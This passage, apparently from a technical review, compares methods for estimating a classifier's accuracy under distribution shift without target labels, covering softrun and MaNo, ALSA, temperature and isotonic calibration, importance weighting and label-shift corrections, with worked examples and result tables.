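A more serious problem is that the quadratic has its minimum at −1 and rises again below it. A logit of −6 gives $v=13$ and a logit of 2 gives $v=5$, so the class with the strongly negative logit gets more weight than the one with the positive logit. For the logits 4, 2 and −6, softmax gives the first class 0.88 and the third almost nothing. The quadratic with subtraction gives the first and third classes 0.5 each and the second nothing.

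Large negative logits aren't rare. Liu and colleagues point out that training with a softmax loss doesn't shift all the logits up or down together. The sum of the logits therefore stays close to its starting value, near zero, and a large positive logit has to come with negative ones. The quadratic can be defended because a large negative logit also means a large distance from that class's boundary, which is what Xie and colleagues set out to measure, and their norm doesn't depend on which class has the large value. But the quadratic's outputs are no longer useful as class probabilities, and the largest may belong to the wrong class.

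### How the scores compare

Xie and colleagues tested three convolutional networks: ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2, a wider ResNet. They used synthetic shifts (artificial corruptions), subpopulation shifts (new subtypes of familiar classes) and natural shifts (such as a change of visual style). The table gives $R^2$ averaged over the three networks.

| Target data | AC | Entropy | ATC | Energy (MDE) | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
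|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 0.817 | 0.804 | 0.847 | 0.921 | 0.985 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| PACS, styles | 0.437 | 0.438 | 0.486 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home, styles | 0.768 | 0.733 | 0.480 | 0.339 | 0.730 | 0.829 | 0.854 |
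| DomainNet, styles | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.419 | 0.805 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

(For COT on Office-Home the paper prints an average of 0.781, but the three values it gives average 0.829.)

All the methods do well on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but their results differ on natural shifts. On PACS, MaNo's $R^2$ is twice that of AC. COT comes close to MaNo on all three natural shifts. It needs no new normalization, but it assumes that class proportions stay the same.

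The PACS figures are less reliable than their three decimals suggest. Four styles give at most twelve pairs of training and target style, so each $R^2$ is computed from about a dozen points. The low average $R^2$ for mean confidence comes largely from ResNet50, where it was 0.070, compared with 0.594 for ResNet18 and 0.646 for WRN-50-2.

MaNo's advantage also disappeared when Xie and colleagues repeated the test with a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt. Mean confidence had an average $R^2$ of 0.806 on PACS and 0.865 on Office-Home, compared with 0.789 and 0.843 for MaNo. The nuclear norm was the best of the three on PACS, at 0.829, and the worst on Office-Home, at 0.687.

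### What softrun contributes

An ablation with ResNet18 separates the normalization from the scores. It gives these values of $R^2$:

| Score | PACS, softmax | PACS, softrun | Office-Home, softmax | Office-Home, softrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.692 | 0.826 |
| MaNo's $L_4$ norm | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.929 | 0.926 |

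On PACS, the $L_4$ norm with an ordinary softmax does worse than mean confidence, so all of MaNo's gain there comes from softrun. Softrun also improves the nuclear norm enough to overtake MaNo. On Office-Home, the $L_4$ norm helps and softrun adds nothing to it.

The slight fall for mean confidence on PACS may come from how the quadratic treats negative logits. Mean confidence uses only the largest value in each row, which may now belong to a class with a negative logit.

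On the synthetic and subpopulation shifts, Xie and colleagues report that $\Phi$ was above 5, so MaNo used the softmax. Its good results there are due to the $L_4$ norm and provide no evidence about the quadratic. The ablation also lacks an easy comparison with a higher-temperature softmax, which would also flatten the probabilities without changing the order of the classes. Until someone makes this comparison, the PACS result could mean either that the quadratic is a good replacement for the exponential or only that flatter probabilities work better on PACS.

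### What the threshold responds to

Softrun is supposed to drop the softmax when the network is poorly calibrated. But calibration depends on labels, and $\Phi$ depends only on the network's outputs. For the logits 6, 2 and 1, $\Phi$ is 3.0, so softrun uses the quadratic. Doubling them to 12, 4 and 2 raises $\Phi$ to 6.0, so softrun keeps the softmax. Doubling all of a network's logits would increase its confidence without changing its predictions or accuracy. If the network was already overconfident, its calibration would get worse, and softrun would switch to the softmax when it is supposed to drop it.

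Xie and colleagues accept that no normalization can fix a confident network that is mostly wrong. They warn in particular about test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to new data by making its predictions more confident and so may raise $\Phi$ without improving accuracy. They set aside the opposite case, low confidence and high accuracy, as unlikely. But Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in several newer image classifiers, and the quadratic could flatten those classifiers' probabilities further.

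A proposition in the paper's appendix appears to link $\Phi$ to errors. It states that

$$\xi+U+H\le\Phi+\ln\Bigl(e+\frac1c\Bigr),$$

where $\xi$ is one minus the average probability of the correct class, $U$ is the average KL divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and $H$ is their average entropy. But $\Phi$ equals $U+\ln c$, so $U$ cancels and leaves

$$\xi+H\le\ln c+\ln\Bigl(e+\frac1c\Bigr).$$

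This is true of every classifier, because $\xi$ can't exceed 1 and $H$ can't exceed $\ln c$. The proposition therefore doesn't connect a high $\Phi$ with a low error rate.

Since $U$ can't be negative, the same equation implies that $\Phi$ is at least $\ln c$, where $c$ is the number of classes. With 149 or more classes, $\ln c$ is above 5, so softrun keeps the softmax whatever the logits are. Xie and colleagues simulated random logits and found that $\Phi$ nearly always exceeded 5 once there were more than about 25 classes. They suggest making the threshold depend on the number of classes. They also report that $\Phi$ was at most 5 on the natural shifts, but this can't be right for the full version of DomainNet, which has 345 classes, unless their code computes $\Phi$ differently from the formula.

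They argue for the value 5 using Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity lies more than five standard deviations from its mean at most 4% of the time. But in softrun, 5 is a value of $\Phi$, not a number of standard deviations. They call the rule somewhat heuristic and don't claim that 5 is optimal.

They also tried other thresholds with ResNet18. At 3 or below, $R^2$ on PACS fell from 0.827 to 0.541. At 7 or above, $R^2$ on Office-Home fell from 0.926 to 0.777. Of the six thresholds they tried, only a threshold of 5 worked on both datasets. This check requires labels, so someone with a new unlabeled dataset couldn't run it.

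The reports about Office-Home also conflict. Xie and colleagues first call ResNet18 well calibrated on it, then later call the dataset poorly calibrated. The threshold test implies that softrun kept the softmax for Office-Home, because the result is the same at a threshold of 5 as at 0, where the softmax always applies. The ablation implies the opposite, since softrun changed the nuclear norm's $R^2$ from 0.692 to 0.826. So it isn't clear which normalization produced the Office-Home results.

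### From correlation to error in points

A regression can absorb overconfidence if the overconfidence grows steadily as accuracy falls, so a biased score can still have a high $R^2$. These are the mean absolute errors in points from the regressions that Xie and colleagues fitted, averaged over the same three networks:

| Target data | AC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
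| ImageNet, corruptions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Office-Home, styles | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| DomainNet, styles | 4.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

MaNo is clearly best on the first three datasets, where softrun kept the softmax. On DomainNet and Office-Home, it is no better than a regression on mean confidence. The paper doesn't report errors in percentage points for PACS, where MaNo's gain in $R^2$ was largest.

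A line fitted on one kind of shift can also fail on another. In one test, Xie and colleagues fitted lines on corrupted ImageNet photographs and applied them to newly collected photographs with different corruptions. MaNo's scores stayed near its line, but scores based on mean confidence followed a separate trend that the old line didn't fit.

Liu and colleagues give a starker example of estimates that correlate with the true accuracies but are far from them. They estimated how well networks classify scientific papers by subject as the field changes over the years. For one network, the ATC estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracies but a mean absolute error of 25 points.

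### Learning from logits directly

Their own method, ALSA, skips the softmax and uses source labels to learn which logits go with correct predictions. It places a number of anchors among the logits of the source data. Each anchor has a position $a_k$, a strength $r_k$, which is positive where predictions tend to be right and negative where they tend to be wrong, and a number $v_k$ that controls how quickly its influence fades. For an input with logits $z$, the estimated chance of a correct prediction is

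$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k r_k\,e^{-v_k^2 d(z,a_k)^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between $z$ and $a_k$. Training adjusts all three properties of the anchors to predict which source answers were correct. If an input is too far from every anchor, ALSA gives it a chance of $1/c$, as for a random guess. The average over the target inputs is the estimated accuracy, so no regression on altered datasets is necessary.

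ALSA can learn that a confident prediction of one class is less reliable than an equally confident prediction of another, which AC and ATC can't. It handles a confident error well only if similar logits often came with errors in the source data, or if the logits are unlike any seen there. In case A, where the same outputs have become less reliable, it would fail like the other methods.

Liu and colleagues argue that the softmax loses information about the size of the logits. ALSA discards that information too, because it uses the angle between vectors, which doesn't depend on their lengths. It gives a prediction with logits 6, 2 and 1 the same chance of being right as one with logits 12, 4 and 2, while the softmax distinguishes them. Where ALSA does better, this may be because it ignores length, as the quadratic nearly does.

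ALSA's gains were largest on severe shifts. On Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in different settings, its error was 7.8 points, compared with 38.7 for AC and 11.4 for COT. When the target was handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, the errors were 3.1 for ALSA, 13.3 for AC and 5.0 for COT. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, ALSA's error was 6.6, higher than COT's 2.4 and ATC's 3.9. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, ALSA's error was 3.2, compared with 0.8 for ATC.

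## What temperature scaling on source data repairs

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses source labels to correct a classifier's overconfidence on the source data. It does not correct the error that the shift adds.

### Fitting the temperature

The method divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. To use it for an accuracy estimate:

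1. Hold out some labelled source data that the network didn't train on.
2. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on them:
$$T^*=\arg\min_T\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}.$$
3. Divide the logits of the target inputs by $T^*$ and apply the softmax.
4. Recompute the estimate from the new confidences. DoC and ATC also need new source confidences, preferably from labelled data that played no part in fitting $T$.

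Suppose a two-class network gives every input confidence 0.95 but gets 80% right. The best $T$ is 2.12, which lowers every confidence to 0.80. The predictions don't change, so accuracy and the disagreement between two networks stay the same.

The correction often works well on new data from the same distribution. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted $T$ for a leading ImageNet classifier on half of the validation images. ECE on the other half fell from 0.262 to 0.030. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, and a leading ImageNet classifier gets far fewer than 26% of the images wrong. The classifier must therefore have been mostly underconfident, so the fitted $T$ was probably below 1.

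Minimising log loss does not guarantee a signed gap of zero, even on the data used for the fit. With two classes, let $m_i$ be the difference between the two logits before scaling, $s_i$ the confidence after scaling, and $C_i$ 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_i m_i\,(s_i-C_i)=0.$$

For AC to equal accuracy, the same sum would have to be zero without the weights $m_i$, which make the most confident predictions count most. Classifier A from the comparison of ECE and signed gap shows the difference. It is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 70% of the time at 0.6. These errors cancel, so its AC and accuracy are both 0.75. If the task has two classes, the best $T$ is 1.42, and temperature scaling lowers the confidences to 0.82 and 0.57. ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.08, but AC falls to 0.70, five points below the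 accuracy.

### What the fit cannot reach

Suppose the running example is a two-class task and the network's logits are twice as large as they should be. Its confidences are then 0.997, 0.90 and 0.50 instead of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50. Fitting the temperature on source data gives $T=2$, which restores the original confidences.

| | AC on source (accuracy 0.80) | AC on target | Error in case A | Error in case B |
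|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.87 | 0.82 | +27.9 points | +6.4 points |
| $T=2$, fitted on source | 0.80 | 0.755 | +21.5 points | 0 |
| Logits divided by a further 9.4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0 | −21.5 points |

The fitted temperature removes all of the error in case B but only 6.4 points of it in case A. Fitting a second temperature on the source data would give $T = 1$ and change nothing, because the classifier is already calibrated on that data.

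A further temperature of about 9.4 would lower AC to the true accuracy of 0.54 in case A. But nobody could find this temperature from source labels, and with it AC would be 0.55 on the source data, where the accuracy is 0.80. It doesn't calibrate the classifier on the target data either. The three confidences become 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50, while the accuracies in case A are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30. The estimate is right only because underconfidence in the first group cancels overconfidence in the other two.

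Temperature scaling helps DoC less than AC because DoC already subtracts the source gap. In this example, DoC's estimate is 0.750 before scaling and 0.755 after. ATC's estimate is 0.70 at every temperature because, with two classes, changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the confidences. Garg and colleagues note that ATC's effective threshold therefore stays the same.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. An input with logits 1.8, 0 and 0 has confidence 0.75, and one with logits 0.8, 0 and −20 has confidence 0.69. At $T=2$ these become 0.55 and 0.60, because the first input has two other classes that gain probability and the second effectively has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore change which inputs fall below ATC's threshold.

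### One temperature for right and wrong answers

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence of correct predictions along with that of wrong ones. In case A, these are the mean confidences at the three temperatures:

| | Correct predictions, $s_c$ | Wrong predictions, $s_w$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.887 | 0.739 | 0.149 |
| $T=2$ | 0.819 | 0.679 | 0.140 |
| Divided by a further 9.4 | 0.551 | 0.526 | 0.025 |

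If the two means stay fixed, AC changes with accuracy at a rate equal to this difference, so after the last step a change in accuracy could hardly move AC.

Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. A classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether common calibration methods help detect misclassified inputs. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

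On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling with a $T$ fitted on validation data made AUROC slightly worse, and even a $T$ chosen with the test labels barely improved it. This is expected, because temperature scaling mostly preserves the order of the confidences.

Some methods applied during training to improve calibration did more harm. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered AUROC to 86.9%. Zhu and colleagues found that both methods made the network underconfident on its correct answers, so the confidences of correct and wrong answers overlapped more. But focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already handles well, reduced ECE to 1.6% and barely changed AUROC, at 90.7%.

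Zhu and colleagues' own method looks for network weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. It reduced ECE to 0.5% and raised AUROC to 93.8%. Shift made errors harder to detect with both networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AUROC averaged 79.5% for the ordinary network and 84.7% for theirs.

### Whether calibration helps the estimators

Two of the main papers on label-free estimation disagree about temperature scaling. Guillory and colleagues fitted $T$ on the ImageNet validation set and compared ten approaches, including AC with temperature scaling, across 12 networks and six natural shifts. Only their own three measures did better than plain AC, so temperature scaling did not improve AC.

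Garg and colleagues, by contrast, found that temperature scaling reduced AC's error in all 20 of their comparisons, often by more than half. The table shows mean absolute errors, in points, before and after scaling for five of those comparisons.

| Target data | AC | DoC, no regression | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 → 6.0 | 8.1 → 5.8 | 3.9 → 2.2 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
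| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 7.9 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 2.6 → 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 → 12.8 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 3.1 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 → 2.4 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.6 → 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 41.7 → 29.9 | 35.1 → 29.3 | 21.7 → 20.1 | 19.1 → 18.3 |

AC gains the most from temperature scaling because it made no use of source labels before. After scaling, it is usually almost as accurate as DoC, as expected once the source gap is gone. On the satellite images, however, AC's error is still 8.4 points larger than DoC's, which implies that a source gap of at least that size remained after scaling. Temperature scaling increased the error of ATC with entropy in six comparisons, including on the corrupted ImageNet photographs.

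In the last row, most of AC's error on new subtypes of familiar objects remained after scaling, so the source gap accounted for less than half of it.

Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that differences in calibration error may explain some of the conflict. Neither paper reported how well calibrated its classifiers were, before or after scaling, so nobody can check this from the published results. Both papers could be right in at least two ways. One is the cancellation in classifier A. The other is a classifier that is underconfident on source data and overconfident after the shift. Its fitted $T$ is below 1, so scaling raises confidences that are already too high on the target data. Guillory and colleagues included several networks trained on heavily altered images, and such training affects calibration. But there is no direct evidence for either explanation, and Garg and colleagues' improvements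 are too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

### Isotonic regression and a controlled test

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the question on synthetic data, where they could control the shift and measure the calibration error. Instead of temperature scaling, they used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the fraction of correct predictions near it on labelled data, without letting the result fall as the original confidence rises. Suppose four equally large groups at confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have accuracies of 0.55, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. The second group is more accurate than the third despite its lower confidence, so isotonic regression pools them and gives both their average accuracy, 0.65. The new confidences are 0.55, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85.

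Isotonic regression can raise some confidences and lower others, which a single temperature can't do in a two-class task. It also makes the signed gap exactly zero on the data it is fitted to. But it needs more labels than temperature scaling, because with few labels it fits noise.

The data had two features and two classes. In one scenario, a straight line best separated the classes, and hard inputs lay close to it. In the other, the class depended on the distance from a circle, and hard inputs lay at intermediate distances. In both, 20% of the training inputs were hard, and the shift raised this share to 40%, 50% and 60% without changing the relation between input and label. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven classifiers, none of them a neural network: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest and two forms of gradient-boosted trees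 (XGBoost and LightGBM). They used 25,000 labelled inputs to fit the isotonic regression and another 25,000 to set up DoC and ATC. For each classifier and mix of easy and hard inputs, they then estimated accuracy on 1,000 random batches of 500 inputs. Earlier studies used whole datasets, but batches of this size are closer to what a monitoring team would have.

The averages over all classifiers and mixes, in percentage points, were as follows.

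| | Linear boundary, before → after | Circular boundary, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 3.9 → 0.9 | 10.0 → 4.6 |
| Error of AC | 2.4 → 1.3 | 6.1 → 4.2 |
| Error of DoC, no regression | 3.2 → 1.6 | 5.4 → 4.3 |
| Error of ATC | 6.6 → 4.9 | 8.6 → 12.6 |

Calibration clearly helped AC and DoC on average. An error of about one point is close to the best possible here, because the accuracy of a batch of 500 varies that much by chance. The averages for the circular boundary include logistic regression and naive Bayes, which couldn't represent the boundary and had large errors under every shift. For the other five classifiers, calibration reduced AC's average error from 2.1 points to 1.1.

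The jump in ATC's error comes from logistic regression. On unshifted data with the circular boundary, ATC's error for that classifier rose from 2.0 points to 64.6, so ATC must have estimated an accuracy of about 15% when the true accuracy was 80%. Isotonic regression probably gave a large share of the predictions the same confidence, in which case a threshold counts either all of them or none. Without logistic regression, calibration would have lowered ATC's average error from 6.9 points to 5.9, but only because of nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. For the remaining four classifiers, calibration raised ATC's error from 1.6 points to 2.7.

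In a second experiment, Kivimäki and colleagues ensured calibration by drawing confidences at random and then making each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence. As they shifted the mix towards lower confidences, AC's estimates remained correct on average, but ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy, as in case B. The 95% intervals from the Poisson binomial distribution contained the batch's accuracy about 95% of the time.

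In the experiment with the seven classifiers, the error of calibrated AC correlated with calibration error at 0.98 for the linear boundary and 0.99 for the circular one. For calibrated ATC, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.61. AC's high correlation is not very surprising, since its error on a dataset is the signed gap, whose size equals the calibration error whenever all the gaps have the same sign. Before calibration, AC's correlation for the linear boundary was only 0.58. Gaps can cancel in an uncalibrated classifier, and they almost did for naive Bayes on unshifted data with the circular boundary, where the calibration error was 21.4 points but AC was off by only 2.1.

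### Calibrated on the source, wrong on the target

Logistic regression on the circular data is the clearest case of source calibration failing under pure covariate shift. Its calibration error on unshifted data was 0.1 points after isotonic regression. The estimates in the table follow from the accuracies and errors that Kivimäki and colleagues report.

| Share of hard inputs | Accuracy | Calibrated AC | Calibration error |
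|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the source data) | 80.1% | about 80% | 0.1 points |
| 40% | 65.8% | about 79% | 13.9 points |
| 50% | 59.4% | about 79% | 20.1 points |
| 60% | 51.8% | about 79% | 27.2 points |

In the last row, AC is 26.8 points too high, although every input has the same label probabilities as before. The accuracies are consistent with a classifier that gets about 94% of easy inputs and 23% of hard ones right, which averages to 80% when 20% of inputs are hard. The calibrated classifier seems to give nearly every input a confidence close to this average, so AC barely changes when the share of hard inputs does.

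The cause is the one that can produce case A without concept shift: easy and hard inputs share a confidence value, and their mix changes. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is right on input $x$, which stays the same under covariate shift. Calibration concerns the accuracy at each confidence value $s$, which is an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=s)=E\bigl[r(x)\mid\text{confidence}=s\bigr].$$

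Fitting on source data makes this average equal $s$ only for the source mix of easy and hard inputs. In a two-class task, neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can separate the easy inputs from the hard ones, because each method gives inputs with the same original confidence the same new confidence.

Source calibration is safe if the confidence equals $r(x)$ for every input, because average confidence then matches expected accuracy on any mix of inputs. The boosted trees came close to meeting this condition. With the circular boundary, LightGBM's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.9%, almost exactly the best any classifier could achieve, and its calibration error rose only from 0.5 to 1.1 points. AC was off by about one point throughout, with or without isotonic regression. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that this may be largely because the data are simple, with only two features.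 In real images and patient records, easy and hard inputs can share a confidence value in many more ways.

The finding that source calibration deteriorates under shift dates back to at least 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. The calibration methods generally did worse on shifted data, according to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the results.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) shows a similar failure when people disagree about the right answer. It compares a $T$ fitted on single labels with one fitted on the spread of answers from many annotators. The second $T$ was higher for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of about 1.3 for CIFAR-10 images and 2.2 to 3.5 for ambiguous sentence pairs. Isotonic regression fitted on single labels fell short in the same way. For an accuracy estimate, which labels to fit $T$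 on depends on who supplies the labels that define accuracy. If a hospital judges the model against one doctor's opinion per scan, a temperature fitted on a panel's majority opinion could make AC too high.

One of Dogah's results suggests that the mix of inputs matters as well. On the harder of two sets of ambiguous sentence pairs, three language classifiers got 50% to 53% right. After ordinary temperature scaling on separate validation data, their ECE on these pairs was between 0.15 and 0.24. Refitting $T$ on half of the ambiguous pairs reduced the ECE to about 0.05 on the other half, but this required human labels for the kind of data being tested.

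## Correcting confidence for target data that have no labels

Temperature scaling on source data does not correct the calibration error that the shift adds. Several methods try to correct that error too, without target labels. Each relies instead on an assumption about the shift, and fails when that assumption is false.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Any correction computed from unlabelled outputs changes the estimate by the same amount in cases A and B of the running example, so it can be right in at most one of them.

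Choosing a temperature runs into the same problem. Raising $T$ lowers the confidence of every input whose logits are not all tied, so each temperature gives a different AC. Knowing which temperature makes AC correct therefore means already knowing the accuracy. The algorithm in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) first adjusts the source accuracy to estimate target accuracy, then fits the confidences to that estimate. This may make individual confidences more useful, but their average would mostly reproduce the estimate.

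The inputs contain more information than the classifier's outputs, but not always enough to determine target accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that, for classifiers in general, exact knowledge of the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ determines the target accuracy if and only if it also determines $p_T(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and label on the target.

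If $p_T(y\mid x)$ is known, so is the classifier's accuracy, because accuracy is the average of $p_T(\hat y(x)\mid x)$ over the target inputs, where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class. Conversely, suppose that two different relations, $p$ and $p'$, both fit everything known. A classifier can predict, for each input, the class with the largest value of $p(j\mid x)-p'(j\mid x)$. These differences sum to zero over the classes, so the largest is positive wherever $p$ and $p'$ disagree. The classifier is therefore more accurate under $p$ than under $p'$, and the available data can't determine which accuracy is correct.

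In the earlier example with two kinds of input, the chance that an input of kind 1 belongs to the first class is 0.69 under covariate shift and 0.90 under label shift. This is why the same data were consistent with accuracies of both 72.5% and 84%. Assuming one type of shift rules out one of these accuracies.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, an input has the same chance of a correct prediction on the target as on the source. Only its frequency changes. Importance weighting therefore counts each labelled source input in proportion to how much more common such inputs are on the target:

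$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},\qquad \mathrm{acc}_T=E_S\bigl[w(x)\,C\bigr],$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

For example, in case A, the classifier gets every easy input right and half of the hard ones at confidence 0.95. Since both datasets contain 1,000 inputs, each weight is the target count divided by the source count.

| Inputs at confidence 0.95 | Source | Correct on source | Target | Weight | Correct after weighting |
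|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 450 | 200 | 0.444 | 200 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| All | 500 | 475 | 400 | | 300 |

The weighted estimate is 300 correct out of 400, or 75%, which equals the true accuracy at this confidence in case A. The calculation uses only source labels.

The weights must depend on the inputs. Weights computed from the confidence alone would be $400/500=0.8$ for all 500 source inputs, and the estimate would then be 380 out of 400, or 95%, as in case B.

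Nobody can count how often a particular photograph occurs, so in practice people train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of coming from the target, then

$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target inputs used to train it. In the example, $d$ is 0.31 for easy inputs and 0.80 for hard ones, which gives the weights in the table.

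Weighting reduces precision. Half of these target inputs are hard, but only 50 of the 500 source labels provide any information about them. By a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 500 weighted labels give about as much precision as 180 unweighted ones. If the source contained no hard inputs, no weight could make up for their absence. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source.

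The same weights can correct the calibration instead of the accuracy. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) tests two methods that do this, CPCS and TransCal. Both fit a temperature to the weighted, labelled source data. CPCS minimises the weighted Brier score, a squared error, and TransCal minimises a weighted ECE with extra terms for bias and variance.

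For an ImageNet classifier applied to sketches, CPCS raised ECE from an uncorrected 22.3 points to 38.8, and TransCal raised it to 52.2. Salvador and colleagues blame poor weight estimates, caused by the large difference between source and target. The classifier that estimates the weights can easily tell photographs from sketches, so it gives nearly every photograph a weight close to zero, and a few unusual photographs then determine the temperature.

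TransCal did better on Office-Home, where it lowered the average ECE over twelve shifts from 14.0 to 11.3 points, the best result of the six methods compared. The networks in that test had been trained to represent source and target images similarly, which may have supplied the overlap that the sketches lacked.

Importance weighting has also done poorly as a direct estimate of accuracy. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, it had an average error of 13.8 points across 18 groups of shifted data, compared with 12.3 for AC, and it did worse than AC on 17 of the groups. But Garg and colleagues computed the weights in their version of this baseline from confidence alone. If the weights in this comparison were computed the same way, the result is weak evidence against weights based on the inputs.

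Białek and co-authors at NannyML (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine importance weighting with AC. Their estimator, PAPE, is for binary classifiers on tabular data:

1. Train a classifier to separate the labelled reference data from the new data, and convert its outputs into weights.
2. Recalibrate the model's confidences on the weighted reference data.
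3. Apply the new calibration to the new data and compute the expected accuracy, or another measure based on counts of right and wrong predictions.

In the example, this would change a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75. Białek and co-authors tested PAPE on US census data, using more than 900 combinations of model and dataset, and found it more accurate than the alternatives they tried. Census tables have few features compared with images, which probably makes the weights much easier to estimate.

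### Label shift

When the class frequencies change, even a perfectly calibrated classifier needs correcting. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which classes 0 and 1 are equally common on the source, but class 1 makes up 80% of the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 are then four times as high for every input. A probability of 0.7 for class 1 should therefore rise to 0.90 on the target, and a probability of 0.7 for class 0 should fall to 0.37, which means that predictions of class 0 made with 0.7 confidence would be wrong 63% of the time.

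The new class frequencies are unknown, but under label shift the predictions reveal them. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of melanomas and 20% of benign moles, and that 5% of the source moles are melanomas. At the skin clinic it flags 34% of moles. If the clinic's share of melanomas is $\pi$, then

$$0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi)=0.34,$$

so $\pi=0.2$. The accuracy follows directly, as $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.8=0.82$. With more classes there is one such equation for each predicted class. This estimate makes no use of confidence, so overconfidence can't bias it.

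The estimate depends on the moles within each class looking the same as before. Suppose instead that melanomas still make up 5% of the moles, but the clinic's camera raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 31%. The classifier would again flag 34% of moles. Its accuracy would be 70%, so the estimate of 82% would be 12 points too high.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use the class frequencies to calibrate the classifier on the target. Their method has three steps:

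1. Estimate a weight $w_c$ for each class $c$, equal to its target frequency divided by its source frequency.
2. Sort the predictions into bins by the probability $z_c$ that they give to class $c$. For each bin $B$, estimate how often class $c$ is correct on the target:
$$P_T(y=c\mid z_c\in B)\approx\frac{w_c\,P_S(y=c,\;z_c\in B)}{P_T(z_c\in B)}.$$
3. Choose the temperature that brings the probabilities closest to these estimates.

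The numerator uses source labels, while the denominator needs only target outputs. Suppose 10% of source inputs belong to class $c$ and fall in a given bin, the class is twice as common on the target, and 25% of target inputs fall in the bin. Then $c$ should be the correct class for $2\times0.10/0.25=80\%$ of the target inputs in that bin.

Popordanoska and colleagues compared LaSCal with six other calibration methods. The table gives the calibration error summed over classes, averaged over several networks.

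| Target data | No calibration | Temperature fitted on source | Best other method | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced source | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced source | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 5.9 |

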